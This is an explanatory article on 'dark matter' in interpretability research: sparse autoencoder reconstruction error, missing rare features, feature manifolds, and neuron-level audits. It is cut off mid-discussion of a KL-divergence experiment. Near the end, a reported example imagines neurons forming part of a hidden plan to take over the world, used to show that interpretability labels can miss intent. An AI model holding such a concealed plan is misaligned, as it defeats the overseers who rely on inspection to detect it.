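# Two meanings of "dark matter" in interpretability research

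## What are the two things called "dark matter"?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Researchers in the field borrowed the term "dark matter" from astronomy for what their methods leave out, and they use it in two senses. In the reconstruction sense, dark matter is the part of a network's internal state that a tool called a sparse autoencoder fails to capture. In the contextual sense, it is anything that shaped an output (the prompt, the training, the software around the model) but is missing from the record used in an internal analysis. Only the reconstruction sense has a traceable history and a formula, though the influences covered by the contextual sense are also real.

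### The basic concepts

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that an activation taken from the stream halfway through the layers therefore contains the contributions of all the earlier layers.

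A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that the text is in French or that it mentions a dog. Researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of these directions. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that a direction counts as a feature only if pushing the activation along it changes the behaviour in question. They treat the assumption about directions as a useful approximation, because some representations appear to need several dimensions or a nonlinear description.

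Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal case in which two features share a single number. If both features are zero most of the time, the network can store one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. A readout that keeps only the values on one feature's side of zero then recovers that feature almost perfectly, while the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. When both features occur together, they partly cancel, which is called interference. Whether large language models work this way is still open, because neurons that respond to several unrelated things can arise for other reasons.

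A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each entry in the dictionary is a latent. In the standard version, training minimises the average over a large body of text of

$$\|x-\mathrm{Sae}(x)\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $\mathrm{Sae}(x)$ is the rebuilt version, $z$ lists the strengths of the latents and $\lambda$ sets the price of using them. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few latents. Some later designs drop the second term and simply keep the $k$ strongest latents. Either way the demands pull against each other, and the SAE leaves a remainder, the reconstruction error $x-\mathrm{Sae}(x)$. A latent may or may not match a feature that the network itself uses. Much of the literature, including the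 note that gave dark matter its place in this field, says "feature" for both.

Explaining the contextual sense requires three more terms. Context is all the text a model receives for one output: the system prompt written by whoever operates the service, earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents, and the results of tool calls. Post-training is the stage in which developers use demonstrations and preferences to adjust the weights of a model that has already learned to predict text, so that it follows instructions and behaves as they want. The deployment layer is the software around a model in use, such as samplers, routers, filters, memory and tools. According to *How Models Are Made*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, pretraining and post-training change the weights, whereas a prompt changes only the activations for a single call.

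### Olah's missing features

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, introduced the phrase "dark matter" to research on sparse autoencoders in July 2024. He used it in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research reports.

Anthropic had trained an SAE that resolved 13 million features, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Yet Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets cross. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. He argued that if each of these has its own feature, as the neighbourhood does, the SAE's dictionary is too small by a factor of at least a hundred. A dictionary a hundred times larger would have about 1.3 billion features. The missing features would also be rarer than those the SAE had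 found, because text mentions a particular café far less often than its neighbourhood.

Claude could also say who Chris Olah was, although the team was a long way from extracting a "Chris Olah" feature, and the same must be true of a great many other people. Olah thought networks might contain a very large number of features for memorised passages, each of which would almost never fire. He concluded that rare features may make up the vast majority of all features, though he thought them less important because they are uncommon. Unless efficiency improves greatly, researchers might never extract features rarer than some level. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that first showed the brightest stars and now shows fainter ones, but may never show much of the sky.

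SAEs miss rare features because training lowers the average error, and a latent that helps on one token in a billion barely changes that average. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, relay an estimate from Anthropic's researchers that a concept which appears once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary of a billion latents. Their remedy was to take an existing SAE, retrieve text close to a chosen subject such as physics, and train the SAE further on that text alone. To test this, they grouped the tokens in a set of physics papers by frequency and counted how many in each group were among the ten tokens that at least one latent promoted most strongly. The specialised SAE covered a clearly larger share of the rare tokens than one they had trained further on general web text. Tokens are a crude stand-in for concepts, but the test does measure coverage, which is what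 Olah's argument is about.

The argument depends mostly on the step from "the model can answer the question" to "the model has a feature for the thing". Claude might instead answer a question about a coffee shop by combining a few common features (the neighbourhood, the trade, part of a name) with associations stored in its weights. There could then be far fewer than a hundred missing features for every one found. Olah gave his note a title with a question mark, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the collection like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

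Nick Cammarata, formerly of OpenAI and now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the standard story of superposition but now thinks it is wrong. The newsletter Hyperdimensional describes how he re-examined a neuron in a vision model that the literature had long treated as responding to an unrelated mix of cats and cars. He concluded that it detects V-shaped things. If most neurons turned out to have a similarly coherent function, researchers would have less reason to posit a huge hidden population of features, and the San Francisco estimate would lose much of its support. The newsletter cautions that Cammarata may well be mistaken.

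### From missing features to unexplained variance

The reconstruction error is the same size whichever theory of features is true, because it is the result of a subtraction. In October 2024, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) applied the phrase to this error, defining dark matter as "unexplained variance in activations". To measure it, one runs the model on a body of text, passes each activation through the SAE, subtracts the output from the original, and averages the squared length of the difference. Dividing this average by the variance of the activations gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation.

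Their motive also differed from Olah's. He feared that there are too many features to list, whereas they were responding to evidence that part of the activation may not consist of listable features at all. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier plotted reconstruction error against the number of latents and found that the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. If that curve holds, adding latents would never remove all of the error. Gao and colleagues speculated that activations contain some denser structure, perhaps akin to random noise, which no sum of a few directions can capture.

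The share of features missing from a dictionary and the FVU both belong to the reconstruction sense, but they can differ widely. A feature that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $a$ adds about $pa^2$ to the average squared error if the dictionary lacks it. If Olah's ratio is right and the dictionary lacks 1.3 billion features that each fire once in a billion tokens, 1.3 of them are active on an average token. Many of the SAEs that Engels and colleagues examined use about 60 latents per token. If all features have similar strength and nearly perpendicular directions, the missing features make up 99% of the total but account for only about 2% of the squared length of the activations. These numbers are only illustrative, since real features vary greatly in strength, but they show why a low FVU is weak evidence that the dictionary is complete. Faint noise in every activation could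 also produce a large FVU even if no features are missing, so a high FVU is weak evidence that the dictionary lacks rare concepts.

Engels and colleagues also accounted for Olah's features. They split the unexplained variance into three shares, one of which comes from absent features that a larger SAE would learn. They distinguish the other two by whether a linear map from the activation can predict them. The older meaning stayed in use, and a month later Muhamed and colleagues used "dark matter features" to mean rare ones. By 2026 the phrase was common enough that Shi and colleagues gave it a section in their chapter on evaluation and another in their chapter on failures, alongside the errors that build up when SAE outputs replace a network's own activations.

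### The contextual sense

Suppose a company's chatbot gives a customer a strange answer, and a researcher tries to explain it from the model's internals. She has the model's weights, the customer's message and a good SAE. She does not have the system prompt, which the company changed the following day, or the document that a search tool added to the conversation. She also does not know that a filter rewrote the last sentence after the model produced it. People who call such things dark matter mean that they shaped the answer but are missing from her analysis.

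No paper is known to have coined this use, and it has no standard definition or measure. The influences themselves are familiar, and writers usually describe them in ordinary words. *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the data, the model's goals, its architecture, the system around it and the context of inputs and outputs as components that together produce a model's behaviour. The list is a good inventory of what an internal record might omit, but it belongs to a discussion of causes. The contextual sense also claims that a particular record lacks some of those causes.

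The closest analogue with a named author comes from outside the field. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, writes of "semantic dark matter" in a 2026 essay in the institute's newsletter, *Parallax*. He means the unseen factors that make a theory work in a given setting without threatening its basic assumptions. Philosophers of science call some of these auxiliary theories. In his view, Darwin's natural selection is one such factor for the second law of thermodynamics, because it explains how functional order can increase locally while entropy rises overall.

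His literary examples are closer to the chatbot example. He describes a translator of Flaubert's *Bouvard et Pécuchet* who read the 1,500 books that Flaubert had read for the novel, because its words only imply what its author and first readers had in mind. The printed text is a record that omits the influence of those books, but anyone with enough patience can still read them. At the end of the essay, Krakauer touches on AI and describes benchmarks as small probes of the context on which a system's behaviour depends. He doesn't mention sparse autoencoders or activations there, and nothing suggests that the contextual sense of "dark matter" comes from him. The resemblance is still useful because it shows that something can be "dark" to the reader of a record even when it is available elsewhere.

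### Does either sense fit the metaphor?

Olah explained in a footnote that he was using "dark matter" in its original astronomical sense, "matter we could not observe directly, but whose influence we can observe". Astronomers later concluded that it is probably an exotic substance, unlike the matter of stars and planets. Olah chose the older, broader meaning because he thought interpretability resembled the cosmology of the early twentieth century more than that of the twenty-first.

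Olah's rare features, if they exist, meet both conditions. Nobody has seen the feature for a given coffee shop, and the evidence for it is that Claude correctly answers questions about the shop.

The term "dark matter" fits the reconstruction error less well, because anyone with the model and the SAE can compute the error vector exactly. Researchers can't yet interpret the error, which is by construction the part of the activation that the latents did not account for. It does affect the model's predictions, which get worse when the SAE's output replaces the true activation.

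A missing system prompt poses the opposite problem. It is plain text that anyone who had it could read quickly, and it is dark only because nobody kept it or because those who did have not shared it. It affects the output, but a researcher may have no way to notice. Astronomers inferred dark matter because visible matter did not move as a law of gravity predicted. Researchers have no comparable law to predict what a model would have written under a different system prompt. Unless they rerun the model with the prompt restored, an answer changed by a hidden instruction can look just like one the model would have given anyway.

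So each use of "dark matter" refers to what is missing from some record, and different people could fill the gap in each case.

| Use of "dark matter" | What is missing | Relative to what record | Unit | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction sense: rare features | Features that have no latent | The SAE's dictionary | A number of features, which researchers can only estimate | Builders of larger or more efficient dictionaries, if the features are within reach at all |
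| Reconstruction sense: unexplained variance | An interpretation of the error vector | The activations at one layer | Fraction of variance unexplained | Anyone with the model and the SAE can compute the vector; nobody can yet read all of it |
| Contextual sense | Prompts, training history and deployment software that shaped the output | Whatever the analyst saved or received | None in general use | The developer or operator who held the prompts, logs and training records |

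## What does a sparse autoencoder leave unexplained?

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of strengths $z$, one for each latent:

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

The decoder then adds up the latents' directions, weighted by those strengths:

$$\hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. The function $\sigma$ makes the list sparse. In a TopK SAE, it keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold, and $\sigma$ zeroes any strength that falls below it. Training minimises the average of

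$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+S(z),$$

where the charge $S$ for using latents is zero in a TopK SAE and $\lambda$ times the number of active latents in a JumpReLU SAE.

Whatever the SAE outputs, one can write $x=\hat x+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. The equation holds for a terrible SAE as well as for an excellent one, so it tells a researcher nothing until she measures $\varepsilon$. The usual measure is the FVU:

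$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}x\|^2}.$$

Suppose that activations have only three coordinates and average to zero, so that the squared length of each activation is its contribution to the variance. Let $x=(3,4,1)$ and let the SAE return $\hat x=(3,\,3.5,\,0)$. The error is $(0,\,0.5,\,1)$. Its squared length is $1.25$, and that of $x$ is $26$, so the SAE has missed 4.8% of the squared length. Now suppose that a later component reads only the third coordinate. It receives 0 instead of 1, so it loses everything it needs. If the SAE had returned roughly $(3,\,2.88,\,1)$ instead, the squared error would have been the same, but the component would have received the correct input.

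Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, not by how much the later layers depend on it, and the two aren't necessarily correlated. Before late 2024, most researchers judged how badly SAEs fail by the model's performance with the SAE's output inserted. Engels and colleagues instead studied the error vector itself.

### Predicting the error from the activation

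The study used 329 SAEs that other groups had already trained. Most came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and the rest came from Llama Scope, a similar collection for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The Llama SAEs all have 50 latents active per token. The Gemma SAEs vary in width (the number of latents in the dictionary) and in how many latents are active per token. They vary most at layer 12 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 20 of the larger one, so the results on scale come mainly from those two layers.

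The researchers ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each from the Pile, a large public text collection. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 to fit each regression and the other 97,000 to test it.

Both regressions are linear. The first fits a matrix $B$ so that $Bx$ approximates the error vector $\varepsilon$. The second fits a vector $a$ so that $a\cdot x$ approximates $\|\varepsilon\|^2$, the squared size of the error. The score for both is $R^2$, the share of variance in the target that the prediction accounts for on the test data.

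Engels and colleagues report in their abstract that they could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. Across individual SAEs, $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the norm.

They also ruled out some simpler explanations. The full activation predicted the size of the error better than the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length or the model's loss on the token did, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better. The matrix $B$ also did more than correct for shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs to return vectors that are slightly too short. The Gemma reconstructions are about 10% too short, but if $B$ only corrected for this, its prediction would point in the same direction as $x$, with a cosine near 1. The actual cosine was about 0.5.

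A linear function can predict the squared length of some vectors. Suppose an activation $x$ is a sum of perpendicular unit vectors $y_i$, each either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$, and let $a=\sum_i s_i y_i$ be the sum over all of them, on or off. If only a feature of strength 3 is on, $a\cdot x=9$, which is the squared length of $x$. If a feature of strength 2 is also on, both equal $9+4=13$. The prediction becomes approximate when strengths vary and directions are only nearly perpendicular. Engels and colleagues therefore use how well a linear regression predicts squared length as a rough test of whether a vector is a sparse sum of features. Ordinary activations pass it almost perfectly. SAE errors pass it fairly well, as they would if they consisted largely of features the dictionary has not yet learned.

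A linear map can predict an SAE's error vector perfectly even when the SAE has learned nothing. If the SAE always outputs the average activation, its error is $x$ minus a constant, which is a linear function of $x$. Linear predictability therefore starts high and declines as the SAE's own nonlinear step accounts for more of the error. This fits the trend that Engels and colleagues report, in which $R^2$ for the error vector falls as SAEs become wider or use more latents per token. It also means that linearly predictable error is not the same as interpretable error. The matrix $B$ has millions of entries, no sparsity, and no accompanying list of concepts.

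### Linear and nonlinear error

The regression splits the error in two. The linear error is $Bx$, and the nonlinear error is whatever $B$ fails to predict. To track the nonlinear part across SAEs, Engels and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}=1-R^2\big(x,\ \hat x+Bx\big),$$

which is the variance that remains unexplained after one adds the linear prediction to the SAE's output. It is roughly the ordinary FVU multiplied by the share of the error that $B$ misses. To take invented numbers, a small SAE with an FVU of 20%, half of it linear, has a nonlinear FVU of 10%. A larger SAE with an FVU of 15%, a third of it linear, has a nonlinear FVU of 10% as well. The larger SAE is better, but all of the improvement is in the linear part.

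At the two middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionary width increased by several orders of magnitude with the number of active latents held fixed. Allowing more active latents reduced it. At the other layers tested, the nonlinear part also shrank somewhat as width increased, but few SAEs were available there, so the trend is uncertain.

From this they projected what would happen with dictionaries larger than any in the collection. For SAEs at layer 20 with about 60 active latents, they fitted a curve of the form $c+Am^{-\gamma}$ to the total FVU, where $m$ is the number of latents, and a horizontal line at height $h$ to the nonlinear part. The curve levelled off above the line. The two fits divide the unexplained variance into its three pieces:

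- $Am^{-\gamma}$, the absent features, which shrink towards nothing as the dictionary grows;
- $c-h$, linear error that remains at any width;
- $h$, the nonlinear error.

The projection assumes that both trends continue. If nonlinear error starts to fall at widths nobody has trained, or at a different sparsity, the breakdown of the error would change.

Larger SAEs also mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues took pairs of SAEs of different widths and predicted the larger one's error on each token by multiplying the smaller one's error by a single constant. This worked very well, though less so the further apart the two were in size. A researcher can therefore estimate where a large SAE will do badly without training it. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank with width while the nonlinear error on each token barely changed.

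A regression can split any vector into a part it predicts and a part it does not, so evidence is needed that the two parts really differ. Engels and colleagues ran the size test on each part, and the nonlinear error did notably worse than the linear error. They also trained a new SAE on each part, in a case where the parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of about 0.59, against 0.54 for the one trained on linear error. A language model then wrote a description of each new latent and used it to predict where the latent fires. These predictions were about five percentage points better for the latents from linear error.

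All three results point the same way, but the gaps in the last two are small. The FVU of 0.54 for the linear error is also poor. If that error consisted only of ordinary features that a larger dictionary could learn, one might have hoped for a better reconstruction. The results support the claim that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error, but not that it contains none.

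Both parts of the error affect the model's output. Replacing $x$ with $\hat x$ raises the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives little probability to the token that actually comes next. Engels and colleagues inserted either $\hat x$ plus the linear error or $\hat x$ plus the nonlinear error, and measured how much of this increase disappeared. Each part reduced the loss about as much as its size would suggest, with perhaps a slightly larger effect for the linear part. Later layers therefore do not ignore the nonlinear error. But this result is an average over many tokens, so it would not reveal a case like the third coordinate above, where a small part of the error contains everything that one component depends on.

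They then tried to shrink the nonlinear error in two ways. One was to replace the encoder, which selects its latents in a single step and may select poorly even when the dictionary contains the right directions. They froze the decoder and used gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that selects the same number of latents one after another to fit each activation. This lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

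The other attempt used information from earlier in the network. The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the stream at layer 19 and the outputs of two blocks, attention and the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each of these has its own SAE, and Engels and colleagues used the SAEs' outputs to predict the error at layer 20. These outputs predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. The layer-20 SAE's own output predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but they warn that this figure may be misleading because the definition of nonlinear error already includes that output. This attempt was the more successful of the two, but most of the error remained.

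### Does the leftover belong to the network or to the dictionary?

Strictly speaking, it belongs to the pair. If one trains a different SAE on the same network, $\varepsilon$ changes although the network has not. But it still makes sense to ask how much of the error would survive any sparse dictionary. To get at this, Engels and colleagues propose a model of activations:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,y_i+\mathrm{Dense}(x).$$

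The sum runs over ordinary features, only a few of which are active at once. $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ stands for everything else, whether that is the noise-like structure that Gao and colleagues suspected or meaningful features of a nonlinear kind. An SAE with $m$ latents learns the $m$ most common features, slightly wrongly, and its error is then

$$\varepsilon=\mathrm{Dense}(x)+\mathrm{Introduced}(x)+\sum_{i>m}w_i\,y_i .$$

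The last term consists of features that the network has but the dictionary lacks, which is a flaw in the dictionary. $\mathrm{Introduced}(x)$ is error that the SAE creates by learning slightly wrong directions and strengths, so it is not present in the network. Only $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ is a property of the network that no sparse dictionary could capture.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error is mostly absent features and dense structure, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced by the SAE. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they tested this on synthetic data. They treated an SAE's outputs as real activations, which made the SAE's latents the true features by construction. They then passed these activations back through the SAE, deleting dictionary entries to imitate absent features. They added noise to the input to imitate dense structure and noise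 to the output to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and their estimate of the introduced part had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. Each estimate responded only weakly to the other source of noise.

The same check failed when they built activations from 100,000 random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions. As they removed features, the explained variance followed a parabola instead of the expected straight line, even with no noise. They point out that other researchers have also found random vectors to be a poor substitute for real activations. That is reasonable, but it means the method is reliable only if a network's true features are arranged much as SAE latents are, and that is part of what is in dispute.

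If the attribution is right, much of the dark matter that remains after scaling is an artefact of the sparse autoencoder. Using gradient pursuit to choose latents more carefully from a fixed dictionary barely changed the nonlinear error, so a poor encoder is probably not the source. That would mean either that the learned directions are wrong or that some of the dense structure has leaked into the nonlinear part, which Engels and colleagues say is possible.

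### Features that are curves

The dictionary may also fit the network poorly, because some features seem to need more than one direction. In earlier work, Engels and others found representations in the models Mistral and Llama that form circles. These circles are examples of manifolds, which here means curves or surfaces along which the value of a feature varies. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyzed how manifolds might affect an SAE as it grows.

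In one experiment, small SAEs were trained on points drawn from a circle. An SAE with four latents represents the circle crudely, with each latent covering one arc. With 8 or 24 latents, the arcs are narrower, fewer latents are active at any point, and the training loss falls a little further. The loss can keep falling until dozens of latents cover the circle. The extra latents divide the same concept into smaller parts and don't represent new concepts.

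The worry is that an SAE could spend its dictionary on this. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of allocation. Feature $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when $n_i$ latents are assigned to it. Training then chooses the $n_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i n_i=N .$$

If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, an SAE needs only one latent per feature. An SAE with $N$ latents then does best by representing the $N$ most common features, and enlarging the dictionary adds progressively rarer ones. Olah's estimate of how many features an SAE misses is based on this picture.

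Now suppose instead that every feature is a manifold whose loss falls slowly, as $n_i^{-\beta}$, and that features become rarer down the list as $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the optimum, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes, which gives

$$n_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)} .$$

If $\alpha<\beta$, this exponent is shallower than $-1$, and the number of features discovered, meaning those that receive at least one latent, grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta<\alpha$, it is steeper than $-1$, and the few most common features receive a fixed share of all the latents however large the dictionary becomes. The number of features discovered then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, a dictionary a hundred times larger would have latents for only about forty times as many features.

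A single manifold feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple on-off directions. With $\beta$ well below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents learned 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents were used to represent the manifold.

In both regimes the loss falls as a smooth power law, so researchers cannot tell from the usual scaling curves which regime an SAE is in. FVU could be falling because the SAE is finding rarer concepts or because it is approximating a circle more finely.

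Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real network. Their model also assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces, and neither is quite true in practice. But when they let the toy data vary in distance from the centre as well as in position around it, the SAEs stopped tiling early, and extra latents brought no further gain. If real features vary in strength like this, manifolds may use very few of the dictionary's latents.

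### Good scores on untrained networks

An FVU of 15% means that the SAE explains the other 85% of the variance in the activations. It doesn't establish that we understand that 85%, or even that the SAE has found the parts from which the network builds it. To test whether SAEs find such parts, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a control experiment in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing.

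They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models whose weights from before training are also public. They used the trained models, the models with these starting weights, and two scrambled versions. In one, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the other, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a repeated token had a different vector each time.

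To score the latents, Llama 3.1 70B first wrote an explanation of where each one fires. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge which markings were correct. On this test, latents from randomised networks did about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. Only the noise control fell to near chance. Explained variance and other measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar for randomised and trained networks.

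The latents in trained and randomised models did differ in content. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models it stayed low, because most latents responded to only one token or a few. A latent that fires only on the word "bread" is easy to explain, so it gets a high score whether or not the network has learned anything about bread.

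The SAEs may have found real structure in the random networks. Text is itself sparse, since any given word is usually absent, and a random network may pass that structure along. But low FVU and readable latents together still don't show that an SAE has recovered anything the network learned in training. In earlier work on chess transcripts and on single-layer transformers, SAEs did much better on trained models than on random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in small models. Whether these scores distinguish trained networks from random ones therefore depends on the setting, and researchers can address this by running the random baseline every time.

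### Reading the neurons instead

If the dictionary causes much of the dark matter, one response is to stop using a dictionary. Nick Cammarata, the critic of superposition at Goodfire, argues for this in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". According to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026), he published it on Goodfire's website on 15 October 2026. The essay is about neurons, the individual units that the network already has. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons looked polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things.

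Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes long passages of the essay, including the example of a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another neuron, in a frontier model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata at first took this for an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words.

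The essay's main numbers come from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The audit counts "neuron poles", apparently treating the positive and negative directions of a neuron separately. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He says results are similar in models with up to trillions of parameters.

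He has also returned to GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he could interpret 1.7% of them in 2023. With modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500.

The 1.7% and 90% figures concern different models and measure different things, so thezvi is right to warn against reading them as a rise. The earlier figure comes from the project described in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and a model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, 5,203 neurons (1.7% of the total) had explanations that captured more than half of the variance in their activity. Only a little over 1,000 reached a score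 of 0.8. The 90% figure is based on a judgement about meaning, whether a neuron has "one main job", and a neuron could pass that test even if its description failed to predict most of its activity.

This is the main point of dispute with Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The "iy" neuron shows why, because someone who knows only that it detects "iy" would never guess that it fires on "do it yourself", although someone who has watched it grow can see how its meanings are related.

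The image neuron that Cammarata now reads as a detector of V shapes is a stronger case. It also fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it, so the new description predicts responses that "cats and cars" does not. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions a revision of 30 October clarifying that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

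Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary. The essay has not been peer reviewed, and the technical paper that should describe the language-model experiments is still to come. His boldest suggestion is that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, which he labels highly speculative.

Even if the audit holds up, the reconstruction error will not disappear. The SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied reconstruct the residual stream, whereas the neurons in these audits belong to the MLP blocks. In GPT-2 XL, each of the 48 layers has 6,400 MLP neurons, all of which write to a stream with only 1,600 dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their directions could not all be perpendicular, so different meanings would overlap in the stream. Superposition is a property of a whole set of directions, so it can occur in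 the residual stream even if no single neuron is polysemantic.

Reading neurons directly would also leave some activity unexplained, namely whatever a neuron's description fails to predict, such as the offshoots and the weak activations. There is no error vector, because the neurons are the network's own units and don't need to be reconstructed. One could measure the unexplained activity with the same formula as before, replacing $\hat x$ with the activity predicted from the description. The 90% figure is a count of neuron poles, so it doesn't indicate how large the result would be.

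Nanda's other objection would hold even if the number were small. He argues that it may be possible to make sense of some of what a neuron does, but it will be hard to guarantee that the picture is complete. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The labels for both neurons would be correct but would leave out the plan.

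## Where does the unexplained part mislead a method?

Researchers usually train a dictionary to draw conclusions about the network, and some of those conclusions hold only if the part the dictionary misses doesn't matter. Four common ones are that a good reconstruction is a faithful copy of the activation, that a traced circuit explains an output, that a concept without a latent is absent from the network, and that latents are the best tool for detecting a concept.

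### "High explained variance means a faithful copy"

An SAE that explains 95% of the variance seems to return the activation plus a little noise. In March 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested whether the error behaves like noise. He used OpenAI's GPT-2 small and SAEs that another researcher had trained on its residual stream. He replaced each activation $x$ with the SAE's output $\hat x$ and let the rest of the model run. For comparison, he replaced $x$ with a random point at the same distance,

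$$x_{\text{rand}}=x+\|x-\hat x\|\,u,$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length 1. Both replacements have the same squared error, and therefore the same FVU. To compare the damage, he measured how far each one moved the model's next-token probabilities from the original $P$ to a new $Q$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

which is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ agree on every token $t$.

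Over 2 million tokens, the SAE's output changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the output of attention blocks, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Rescaling $x$ to the length of $\hat x$ without changing its direction had almost no effect, so shrinkage did not explain the gap. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, which means it did not depend on errors adding up over a passage. On many tokens the SAE's output changed the predictions about as much as a typical random point did, but on others it changed them far more.

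Gurnee suspected that random points might be a poor comparison. Suppose that activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 500, and that the other 500 have little effect on later layers. About half of a random step's squared length would then fall in those other 500, whereas the SAE's error lies mainly in the dimensions that affect later layers.

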